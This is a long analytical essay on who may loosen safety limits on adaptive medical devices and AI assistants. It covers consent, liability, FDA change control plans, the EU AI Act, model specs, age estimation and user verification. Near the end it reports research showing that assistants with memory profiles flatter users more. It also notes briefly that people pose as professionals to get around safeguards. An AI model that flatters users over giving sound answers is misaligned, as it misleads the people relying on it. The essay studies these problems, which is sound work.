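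Insulin pens strengthen their argument, because a pen has no software ceiling and its user can already inject a fatal dose. A clinician who trusts someone with a pen but not with a software setting has to explain what danger the software adds. One such danger is that software can repeat a wrong dose all night while the wearer sleeps. That is a good reason to limit unattended dosing, but a weaker one for stopping an adult from choosing a slightly lower glucose target.

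Patients may also value things that researchers do not count. In ADAPT-PD, about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours on it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have cared more about steadiness, a sense of control or side effects at particular times of day. Enthusiasm for a new treatment could also explain some of the preference.

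In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends protective rules on the grounds that people often choose poor means to their own ends, so a rule that stops them can serve those ends. Hearing aids fit this argument well because their users don't want to lose more hearing. ASHA (2022), the US speech and hearing association, notes that people often cannot tell when prolonged amplification is causing damage. By the time they notice the harm, it is too late to prevent it by turning down the volume. The Hearing Care Associations cite studies in which only half to two-thirds of people correctly judged how much hearing they had lost.

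The case is therefore stronger for protection when harm is unnoticed and permanent and the user can get more through a prescriber, and for autonomy when users can see the effect of a change, reverse it quickly and have no good alternative. By this standard, a hard output cap for hearing aids and a soft limit on an adult's glucose target are both reasonable.

### What makes consent valid

A person who agrees to a looser limit needs the capacity to understand and weigh that particular decision. A diagnosis alone does not determine whether they have it. Some commenters wanted the FDA to direct adults with developmental disabilities to a professional before they bought a hearing aid, as it does with children. The FDA declined because nobody had provided evidence that these adults face the same risks as children.

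The person also has to *understand the added risk*, preferably in numbers, because "Your risk of a severe low will triple" could describe a trivial or a serious change. If the risk rises from one in 1,000 nights to three in 1,000, the chance of at least one severe low in a year goes from about 31% to 67%. Averages can also mislead, so a patient considering dual-threshold stimulation should hear that 22 of 35 people had more good hours and 13 had fewer, and that doctors cannot yet reliably predict who will benefit. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that this uncertainty complicates fully informed consent.

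Consent must be voluntary. An employer who wants fewer interruptions or a parent who wants better numbers can pressure someone who would otherwise keep the tighter limit. The person also needs a real alternative. A patient who dislikes adaptive stimulation can have continuous stimulation, but someone whose insurer pays for only one insulin system may have to choose between accepting its ceiling and using an unapproved system. Their consent can still be valid, but it is weak evidence that they consider the risk small.

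Finally, the person must be able to *withdraw* without losing the device or their care. Going back from adaptive to continuous stimulation requires reprogramming, not surgery. But ADAPT-PD's long-term follow-up excluded people who went back, so its results describe only those who chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

### Consent to a system that keeps changing

Dual-threshold software can change the strength of stimulation every few minutes, so the patient could not consent to each change and instead consents to the window of allowed strengths and to how the software adjusts stimulation within it. The clinician should ask for consent again before changing the window or installing software that adjusts stimulation differently. A new drug, a pregnancy or a new job can also change the risk that the patient originally accepted.

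Small increases need particular care because they compound. If a patient agrees to ten successive increases of 5%, the final setting is 63% higher than the first, although no single request sounded large. Each request should therefore show how the new setting differs from the original default as well as from the last setting.

A useful record shows the old and new values, the date, the evidence, who agreed, who made the change and when the new limit expires. The timing of the measurements also matters because surgery can temporarily suppress beta activity. Koeglsperger and colleagues therefore advise waiting at least a month before starting adaptive stimulation. They also advise checking the thresholds periodically, since beta activity varies with medication and as the disease progresses.

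Switching back to the default as soon as a personal limit expires is not always safe. An adult who needs 4 units of basal insulin an hour could wake with very high glucose if the ceiling dropped to 3 overnight. It is better to warn the user in advance and make the change when help is available. The device should return to a setting that the person has used safely. For someone with a stimulator, that could be their previous program of continuous stimulation.

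### Children and their carers

A parent who loosens a child's limit is accepting a risk for someone else, so the parent's tolerance for risk is irrelevant. The parent and clinician have to judge what is best for the child, and an older child should have a say. Regulators sometimes remove the choice. The FDA, for example, does not allow over-the-counter hearing aids for anyone under 18, although some commenters wanted cheaper aids for young people. Hearing loss in children has more varied causes than in adults, some of which need prompt diagnosis, and it can affect speech and learning.

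Carers also need the skill to manage the system. A parent who can build the app for an open-source insulin system may still choose a dangerous correction factor. Diabetes Canada includes caregivers in its advice on these systems and warns that the technical skill to set one up may differ from the skill to evaluate its settings.

A school nurse is in a harder position because the nurse must respond to alarms from a system that someone else chose. Some open-source systems allow remote control, so a parent at work might raise a dose while the nurse is looking at a pale, sweating child. The parent's consent does not make the nurse competent to supervise that dose. The family, clinician and school should agree in writing on the largest dose allowed at school, when to turn automation off and whom to call. Either the nurse or the parent should be allowed to stop extra insulin at once, but neither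 should be allowed to exceed the agreed limits alone.

### When judgment is impaired

Low glucose affects thinking, so a person may dismiss a warning or misread a number just when the setting matters most. People should therefore agree to a looser limit when their glucose is normal, and the device should block any loosening while glucose is low or falling fast. Open-source systems already have a similar rule for meal doses. According to Diabetes Canada, these systems will not recommend a bolus if current or predicted glucose is below the level at which they stop delivering insulin.

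A person can also decide in advance that a partner may treat their low blood sugar even if they refuse help at the time. The earlier decision deserves more weight than the refusal because the person made it while thinking clearly.

Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that automated changes to brain stimulation may affect mood, cognition and the patient's sense of identity. A setting that makes someone elated or impulsive could make them want to keep it. The clinician can return the patient to the earlier setting for a while, then ask again whether they want the new one. If they no longer do, the preference was probably a side effect of the new setting.

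### Clinicians whose patients use unapproved systems

Clinicians whose patients use insulin systems they built themselves did not choose the systems' limits and may not understand them. Morrison and colleagues summarize several surveys from 2020. In one, 5 of 43 healthcare providers were comfortable answering questions about these systems, while 15 were comfortable answering questions about commercial ones. In another, 89% of users considered the self-built systems safe, compared with 27% of providers.

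A British survey of 317 professionals suggests that most were uncertain about the systems rather than hostile to them. Only 2% thought the systems dangerous, 55% were willing to support users and 97% wanted to learn more, yet 91% would not raise the subject with a patient. Wilkinson and de Bock add that 47% would consider such a system if they had type 1 diabetes themselves. A clinician who would consider an option personally but never mentions it is withholding information the patient might want. These surveys predate the CREATE trial, so attitudes may have changed.

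Morrison and colleagues found that some professional bodies put patient choice first, while others warned clinicians of civil and even criminal liability. Fear of liability has led some clinicians to refuse care, which leaves the patient using the same system with less supervision.

Braune and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a consensus of 44 healthcare professionals and four legal experts from more than 20 countries. They ask clinicians to weigh each person's best interest against the risks, and do not recommend open-source systems over commercial ones for everybody. AJMC's *New guidelines offer advice for clinicians as open source automated insulin grows* summarizes the resulting duties: respect the patient's decision, help the patient use the chosen system well, document decisions and disclaimers, and report adverse events promptly.

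The Berlin Institute of Health notes that Braune uses an open-source system herself, so she brings both expertise and a personal stake to the consensus. Nine professional organisations endorsed the statement, but AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers* reports that Australia's main diabetes bodies did not.

Diabetes Canada goes further and tells clinicians to discuss open-source systems alongside other treatments that have evidence of benefit. It also gives specific limits that clinicians can check without knowing how to build the software. Experienced users keep the maximum basal rate within 3 to 4 times their average hourly rate, and the maximum bolus should not exceed a typical dose for a large meal. For someone who averages 1 unit an hour and takes 8 units for a big dinner, the maximum basal rate would be 3 or 4 units an hour and the maximum bolus 8 units.

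### Risk to other people

Consent justifies a risk because the person who accepts it also bears it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues on similar grounds that society may restrict a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Few decisions about limits affect only the person who consents or only other people.

A taxi driver may want to lower the glucose target on an Omnipod 5 from 110 to 100 mg/dL. The driver would benefit from spending less time with high glucose and can accept a few more lows at home. But a low at the wheel could kill a passenger or a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the change and has not agreed to it. Based on Insulet's figures for the two targets, 2,000 hours of driving a year would include about 10 hours below 54 mg/dL at the lower target and 6 at the higher one, if lows were spread evenly over the day. Both figures should be lower for a driver who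 checks glucose before setting off and stops at the first alarm.

The driver's records still matter here because they can show that this person has very few lows, but willingness to take the risk is not a reason to loosen the limit. One solution is for the driver to use a target of 100 at night and switch to a higher one a few hours before work, since earlier insulin keeps acting for hours. The driver and clinician would choose the night-time target, and the authority that licenses drivers would set the rules for the working day.

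### Who is liable

The law differs between countries, but liability usually depends on who made the mistake. Suppose a clinician raises a patient's maximum basal rate from 5 to 8 units an hour and the patient then has severe hypoglycaemia. If the pump delivered 12 units an hour despite the cap, the manufacturer is the likely defendant. If the pump worked properly but the clinician ignored a month of low glucose readings, the patient may have a claim for negligence. If the patient dismissed a clear warning and raised the rate to 20 on their own, they will probably bear much of the loss.

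Off-label prescribing is not negligent in itself, but the clinician should be able to show that it was reasonable for this patient. A consent form helps show that the patient knew about a risk, but it does not excuse a careless dose.

In the United States, a patient's ability to sue over a device also depends on how the FDA reviewed it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design or labelling of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Implanted brain stimulators need this approval, whereas manufacturers can sell many insulin systems after showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. A patient may therefore find it harder to sue over the design of a brain stimulator than over that of an insulin pump.

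Users of open-source systems may have nobody to sue. Volunteers write the software and give it away, and a pump manufacturer can argue that the user altered its product. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

Clinicians' position is less clear. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, wrote that nobody had defined the legal and risk frameworks for these systems, and Braune and colleagues still found conflicting legal advice two years later. A clinician who recommends a particular setting probably takes on more responsibility than one whose patient had already chosen it. The clinician's notes should therefore show which settings the patient arrived with, which the clinician advised changing, and what the patient decided.

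## How regulators approve a device that will change for each user

Regulators usually assess a device once, before sale, using tests of one version. If each copy then adapts to its user, thousands of people may soon have versions that nobody has tested. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that device law assumes performance will stay stable after approval. The main solution is to approve in advance how far a device may change and how the manufacturer must make and test each change.

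### When the device itself has changed

Much personal adaptation leaves the software unchanged. The Omnipod 5's basal formula, for example, is the same for every wearer, so the manufacturer can test it on people with very different needs. Adjusting a setting within its permitted range doesn't change the software either.

Widening the permitted range is a change to the device. Insulet needed a new clearance to add a target of 100 mg/dL, even though the algorithm's design and logic stayed the same, according to the decision summary from Innolitics. Retraining a model on one patient's records is a bigger change because it produces new weights, and earlier test results may not apply to them.

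As recently as December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a bionic foot that adapts to its wearer's gait. It advises manufacturers of such devices to set limits, before sale, on how the devices can change.

### The predetermined change control plan

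In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without submitting a new application for each. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA notes that the law covers all types of devices, not only those with AI.

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three components as the December 2024 version, which explains them as follows.

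The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the description should state whether software or a person will make them.

The *modification protocol* covers how the manufacturer collects new data, retrains and tests the model, and releases updates. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

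The protocol should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of emergencies and each update is allowed to lose up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could bring detection down to 80%. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps detection at 88% or above.

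The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of all of them. This also matters for personal settings, such as push-off and knee flexion on a prosthetic leg.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

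### Changes for one hospital or one patient

The FDA allows a plan to include "local adaptations", which differ between devices depending on the hospital or patient. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change and how often it expects to make one. The labeling should describe any site-specific changes.

For changes that software makes automatically, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of updates. Because plans for automatic changes are more complex, the FDA says only that it will consider them, and it encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It also suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can decline an update and whether the device can return to an earlier version.

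In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition and to tailor it to individual hospitals. It collects new data, checks the recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the new model only at the hospitals concerned. The manufacturer does not need a new application for this. But it would need one if it had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, even though the plan listed the change.

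The group of patients in this example can supply enough data for a proper test, but a single patient usually can't. A manufacturer could instead test the *method* of adaptation by applying it to many people and counting how many adapted copies fail. Even if none of 300 copies failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule of thumb, or 1,000 bad copies among 100,000 users. The plan should therefore also require a check on each person's copy before it takes effect, and a return to the previous version if the copy fails.

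Tidepool Loop is an early example of a device whose clearance included procedures for some later changes. The FDA cleared it less than four weeks after the law on change plans took effect. Such procedures authorize the manufacturer to make those changes, but they don't allow a wearer to set a glucose target below the permitted range.

### Special controls for insulin software

Automated insulin software also has its own federal rule, 21 CFR 862.1356. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that the rule resulted from Tandem's application for Control-IQ. The FDA placed this kind of software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, subject to "special controls". Later manufacturers can rely on substantial equivalence, as Insulet did, but must meet the same controls.

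The rule lets manufacturers choose the maximum dose and the lowest glucose target, but they must support those limits with clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations in which they will use the device. The FDA can also require data collection after sale to look for rare harms. The labeling must advise against use in children unless there is evidence that they can use the device safely, and must report how often severe hypoglycemia occurred in the manufacturer's study.

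These requirements explain why labels exclude some of the people most likely to need personal limits. The Omnipod 5 label warns against use by people who need less than 5 units of insulin a day or who are pregnant, critically ill or on dialysis, because nobody has evaluated its safety in these groups.

The software must also continue to operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, and the manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when the connection fails. The Omnipod 5, for example, enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. It then delivers insulin at no more than the user's programmed rate or a rate based on past insulin use, whichever is lower.

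A bounds check can't catch a false reading that looks plausible. Hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell anemia, can make one of the compatible sensors read too high, and high doses of vitamin C can do the same to another. A false reading of 220 mg/dL is well within the range a sensor can report, so the software may respond with insulin the person does not need. The label therefore warns against using those sensors while taking these substances. Anyone reviewing a personal limit should also ask whether the user takes them.

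The device must keep an *event log* that records the software's commands, the pump's confirmations, any malfunctions, alarms and the user's responses to them, and lost or restored connections. After an episode of severe low blood sugar, an investigator can use the log to see whether the software ordered too much insulin or the pump failed to carry out the order. But the rule's minimum list does not mention changes to settings, so a minimal log might show a large dose without showing who had raised the limit that allowed it. Manufacturers can record more than the minimum, and they should record changes to personal limits and who made them.

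### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's Medical Device Regulation and its AI Act of 2024 apply to most medical AI. Much medical AI counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act and must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. Such a loop can form when insulin software gives too little insulin, the wearer compensates by entering carbohydrates they haven't eaten, and the software learns from those false entries.

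A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could document that a prosthetic leg may raise knee stiffness by up to 20% in response to its wearer's gait. A 15% increase would then need no new assessment, but if the leg raised stiffness by 40%, the provider would have to check whether it still met the requirements.

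Lee and colleagues say the EU has limited scope to approve adaptation in advance. The exemption in Article 43 is quite similar to the American plan, so the tighter constraint may come from the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own assessment and controls on change. It also requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate experience with devices after sale.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

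### Does fine-tuning for one person make someone a provider?

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind AI assistants. These duties include writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification.

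Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, although this threshold is only indicative.

Adapting a model to one user would fall far short of the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so reaching the threshold takes about a third as much text as the original training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 5 trillion. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years produces about 600 million tokens, roughly 1/8,000 of that amount. Training on all of them ten times would still use only about 1/800 of the compute needed to reach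 the threshold.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing training the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model of 100 billion weights once on a lifetime of speech takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a ninetieth of the threshold.

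A company that made adapters for ten million customers could exceed the threshold in total. But each adapter modifies the model separately, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether the company should add up the computing used to make them. The threshold also measures computing rather than the effect on behavior, so a short fine-tune that changed what a model refuses to do would fall below it.

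A company that adapts a general-purpose assistant to calculate insulin doses and offers it to patients can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, however little training it did, because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose. Someone who adapts an assistant for purely personal use does not have the duties that the Act places on professional users.

### Too rigid or too trusting

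One objection to advance approval is that it blocks useful adaptation, because a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor and finds that the new model can predict a patient's deterioration before it begins. The plan did not mention prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise this ability. That delay is justified, because the protocol had no test of whether the predictions were reliable. The restriction is harder to defend when a patient needs a setting slightly outside the plan and has good personal evidence for it, since neither the patient nor the clinician can amend the plan.

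The FDA approves these changes before anyone has tested them, but the manufacturer must test each one before release, against a standard it can't lower afterward. This is a good safeguard for an update that goes to everyone, because the test can be large. It is weaker for a change to one patient's copy, where there is little data. In both cases, the FDA does not review the results before the change takes effect.

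Lee and colleagues conclude that the American approach defers more risk until after sale, while the European one may keep outdated models in use. This is plausible, but they do not compare patient outcomes under the two systems. They recommend that monitoring plans specify in advance what to measure, how much drift is acceptable, when to report it and how to respond. They also propose separate rules for recalibration, retraining and changes to a model's architecture. Under such rules, a small recalibration for one patient could require much less review than a new kind of model.

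Monitoring has to cover individual users as well as averages. Suppose adaptation goes wrong for 1% of insulin users, and their time below 70 mg/dL rises from 2% to 6%, or by nearly an hour a day. The average for all users rises only from 2% to 2.04%, which a manufacturer could easily dismiss as noise. An alert for any user whose own time below 70 doubled would find these people.

Regulators are still working out what to require. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a proposal to set requirements according to how independently a device acts and how much its output matters clinically. A device would also undergo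 a "competency assessment", loosely modeled on the training of doctors, in which it would first take benchmark tests and then be confirmed in clinical use.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk scale but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear much of the cost of stricter rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments and that their advice varied widely.

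According to Katten, monitoring may also have to cover the general-purpose model on which a manufacturer builds its device. This would close a gap for personal adaptation. Suppose a manufacturer tests an assistant adapted to one patient, and the underlying model's developer then replaces it with a new version. The patient's instructions and stored preferences stay the same, but the test results are for a model the patient no longer uses.

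## Which limits the user of an AI assistant may change

In most countries, a company can release a general-purpose AI assistant without a regulator approving its limits. China, however, requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment first, which includes tests of what the model must refuse and what it must answer. Elsewhere, the companies that train the models write most of the limits themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing who may change which limits, and both divide that authority among the company, the business that builds a product on the model, and the person using that product.

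### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the older text and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The examples below come from the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which gives every rule one of five levels. In the Spec, a "developer" is a business that deploys the assistant.

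| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No steps for making a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI only | No erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| Developer | The deploying business | No definitive advice of the kind a licensed professional gives |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly | No insults, unless the user asks for a "roast" |
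| Guideline | The user, even without asking | No swearing, unless the context calls for it |

A ChatGPT user can override the last two levels, which are defaults, but not the first three. A hint is enough to override a guideline, so asking ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate also permits it to swear.

Some limits that affect ordinary users are set at the developer level, so only the business deploying the assistant can loosen them. For example, someone who asks whether to buy a company's stock should get information and perhaps a suggestion to see an adviser, even if they insist on a plain yes or no. An investment firm that builds its own product can change this rule for all its customers at once. An individual customer can't change it, however much evidence there is about that customer.

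Some root rules have an exception for material the user already has. The assistant may translate or tidy up restricted text that the user pastes in, because this adds little risk, but it must not fill in missing steps or correct dangerous details.

When an assistant acts for the user, the user also sets some of the limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant proposes to book a business trip for up to $4,000, finish within 24 hours, and use only the user's saved travel account. It may not go beyond those terms without asking, even if that would benefit the user, and its authority must expire at a set time. OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations, because users may start approving everything automatically, much as nurses override most soft-limit alerts.

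In the 2026 version, the rule that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but suggests it may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

OpenAI also bars personalization in its own consumer products from overriding any rule above the guideline level. If the assistant has learned that someone enjoys crude jokes, it may swear more, but it shouldn't start insulting them until they ask. This limit is sensible because a wrong guess about swearing does little damage and the user can correct it in one sentence.

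### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, that relies less on ranked rules. Anthropic accepts that fixed rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but argues that a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore keeps a short list of "hard constraints" and trains the model to use judgement elsewhere. One hard constraint, as Fortune (2026) reports, is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and no business or user can remove it.

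A business that deploys Claude can widen or narrow Claude's defaults and can give users more trust, though not more than Anthropic gives the business. A hospital could, for example, tell Claude to accept what its staff say about their jobs. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, provided they show no signs of being at risk. Anthropic wants Claude to look more closely at requests to loosen its behaviour than at requests to be careful.

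Unlike a fixed rule, judgement can take account of an unusual person, but it is harder to inspect. A pump wearer can look up the maximum basal rate, whereas a Claude user who gets a cautious answer can't easily tell whether explaining their circumstances differently would have produced a fuller one.

For borderline requests, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across that group. In effect, this sets a separate population limit for each request. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to answer even if most senders have bad motives.

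### What an unverified claim is worth

People often try to loosen a limit by saying who they are. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant about dangerous doses of a common drug. One intends to harm somebody, and 2,000 are nurses who say so. If the assistant gives nurses a fuller answer, the person who intends harm has every reason to claim to be a nurse too. Believing the claim then makes things worse, because about one in 2,000 of the people who make it is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone who asked.

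Suppose the assistant's developer checks professional registration, and the check stops 99 of every 100 false claims. The risk among those who pass falls to about one in 200,000. Nearly all of the reduction in risk comes from the check rather than from the user's statement.

A user's unverified statements can still justify relaxing a limit when the possible harm is modest. Anthropic's constitution would let Claude give more latitude to a user who asks about maximum medication doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people pose as doctors to get around safeguards.

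OpenAI's rule on dangerous instructions is stricter and has no exception for research or education, but statements about the user can tighten it. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the assistant should do the arithmetic, since the formula is in any school textbook. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build it, the assistant should refuse to do the same calculation. This asymmetry makes sense because people are much more likely to claim falsely that they are chemists than that they are building a bomb.

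An assistant's inability to verify what users say about themselves matters even when a user is probably telling the truth. For example, a 41-year-old father of two might ask the assistant to change his mind about a political candidate. The assistant may give him general arguments but should not tailor them to him. If it did, anyone could get a message aimed at a particular voter by pretending to be that voter. An honest user therefore goes without tailored arguments because the assistant cannot tell him from an impostor.

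### Estimating age

Age is the personal fact assistants now check most widely. In January 2026 OpenAI described software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is, when the person is active and their stated age. Adults it wrongly treats as minors can prove their age with a selfie check by an outside company.

OpenAI has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 it began to apply a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which changes several limits, to every minor it could detect. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that teenagers will also lose access to practical details about weapons, even when they show no violent intent.

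Loosening limits for adults has gone more slowly. OpenAI had discussed an "adult mode" that would allow erotica, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode had no launch date after several delays. The existing restrictions still applied to adults.

An age estimate can be accurate enough to justify tightening a limit but not loosening one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of adults. It flags 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the people who get the teenage version are adults. This is annoying for them, but they can verify their age. The software treats the other 820 users as adults, though 10 of them are minors. If the estimate alone unlocked erotica, those 10 minors would have access. Requiring proof of age would lower that number, but many adults would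 have to provide a document or a photograph.

The tighter limits may also fail for users correctly identified as teenagers. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The product failed in five key areas of the group's testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Verified access for professionals

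Security researchers and biologists sometimes need answers that an assistant should withhold from the public. Someone fixing a software flaw may have to show that an attacker could exploit it, and the demonstration is itself a working attack.

OpenAI introduced identity checks for cybersecurity work in February 2026, in a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Members still could not use the models to create malware, steal data, or carry out destructive or unauthorized tests. By August the company had two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The *Changelog* advises members to start with Blue for most defensive work, including using general-purpose models to find vulnerabilities. Both tiers are for "explicitly authorized engagements", so even a trustworthy professional needs permission from whoever is responsible for the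 system under test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a special access programme for vetted life-science customers. OpenAI considers each customer's intended use, how their organization governs the work, and its biosafety and security controls. Members can get detailed answers that could be used for good or harm, but separate filters still block answers related to making weapons.

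These programmes widen the range for a group, based on evidence about its members' identity, purpose and institutional controls. That is the right kind of evidence for a limit that protects other people, but it goes out of date. A researcher can change jobs, and somebody can steal an account, so access should lapse unless the member renews it. Independent researchers may also find it hard to qualify when the test depends on an institution's controls.

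### The same answer for two people

Knowing more about a user can also show that the ordinary limit is too loose. Many people could safely follow general advice to cut calories, but that advice could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. An assistant that knows nothing about the user will usually give the answer that suits most people.

In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing a user's circumstances changes safety ratings of AI advice. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had evaluators rate its safety on a seven-point scale. Some evaluators saw only the question and the answer, while others also knew the user's circumstances. For the most vulnerable users, the same answers scored 5 (safe) from the first group and 3 (somewhat unsafe) from the second.

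The researchers then rewrote the questions to include details that people said they would mention to an assistant. The safety scores did not improve significantly. Users may not know which facts matter, or may leave out embarrassing ones, so an assistant that waits for users to volunteer information will miss some who need more caution.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested whether giving a model the user's background makes its answers safer. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life, each with and without that background. Across six models, adding the background raised safety scores by 43.2%. The researchers also built a system that chooses which questions to ask the user before it answers. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved scores by up to 31.6%.

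Responses score higher for empathy as well as for attention to risk, so some of the gain may come from a warmer tone rather than safer advice. Still, the two studies are strong evidence that an assistant can't judge the safety of personal advice from the question alone.

These findings do not show how often personal information should tighten a limit rather than loosen it, because the researchers deliberately included people in difficult circumstances. A test built around experienced nurses or mountaineers would probably find many answers that were too cautious. But when an assistant's defaults suit a typical adult, the people in most danger are those who are more vulnerable, and they seldom ask for a tighter limit. A clinic that reviews limits only when a patient wants more can likewise overlook patients who need tighter ones.

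OpenAI includes some of this in its rules. Asking where to buy rope is ordinary, but if the user has just mentioned losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, the assistant should respond to a possible risk of suicide. Most people who write such a message are probably not in danger, and the extra caution only gives them a slightly odd reply, but if the assistant misses someone who is at risk, that person could die.

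### Memory and approval

An assistant that remembers its user could notice such signs earlier, but it could also learn what the user likes to hear. OpenAI's 2026 Spec has a new section on how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several of its rules. The model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user wants that, and it should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred. Inferred preferences never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. An assistant that pays bills automatically should still ask before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

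According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the updated Model Spec also allows users to explicitly ask for an answer slanted toward a particular point of view, but the model should not assume that someone wants one merely because it expects them to enjoy it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

There is evidence of this weakness. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without them. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of a sound answer. Memory profiles, which summarize what a model knows about a person, produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

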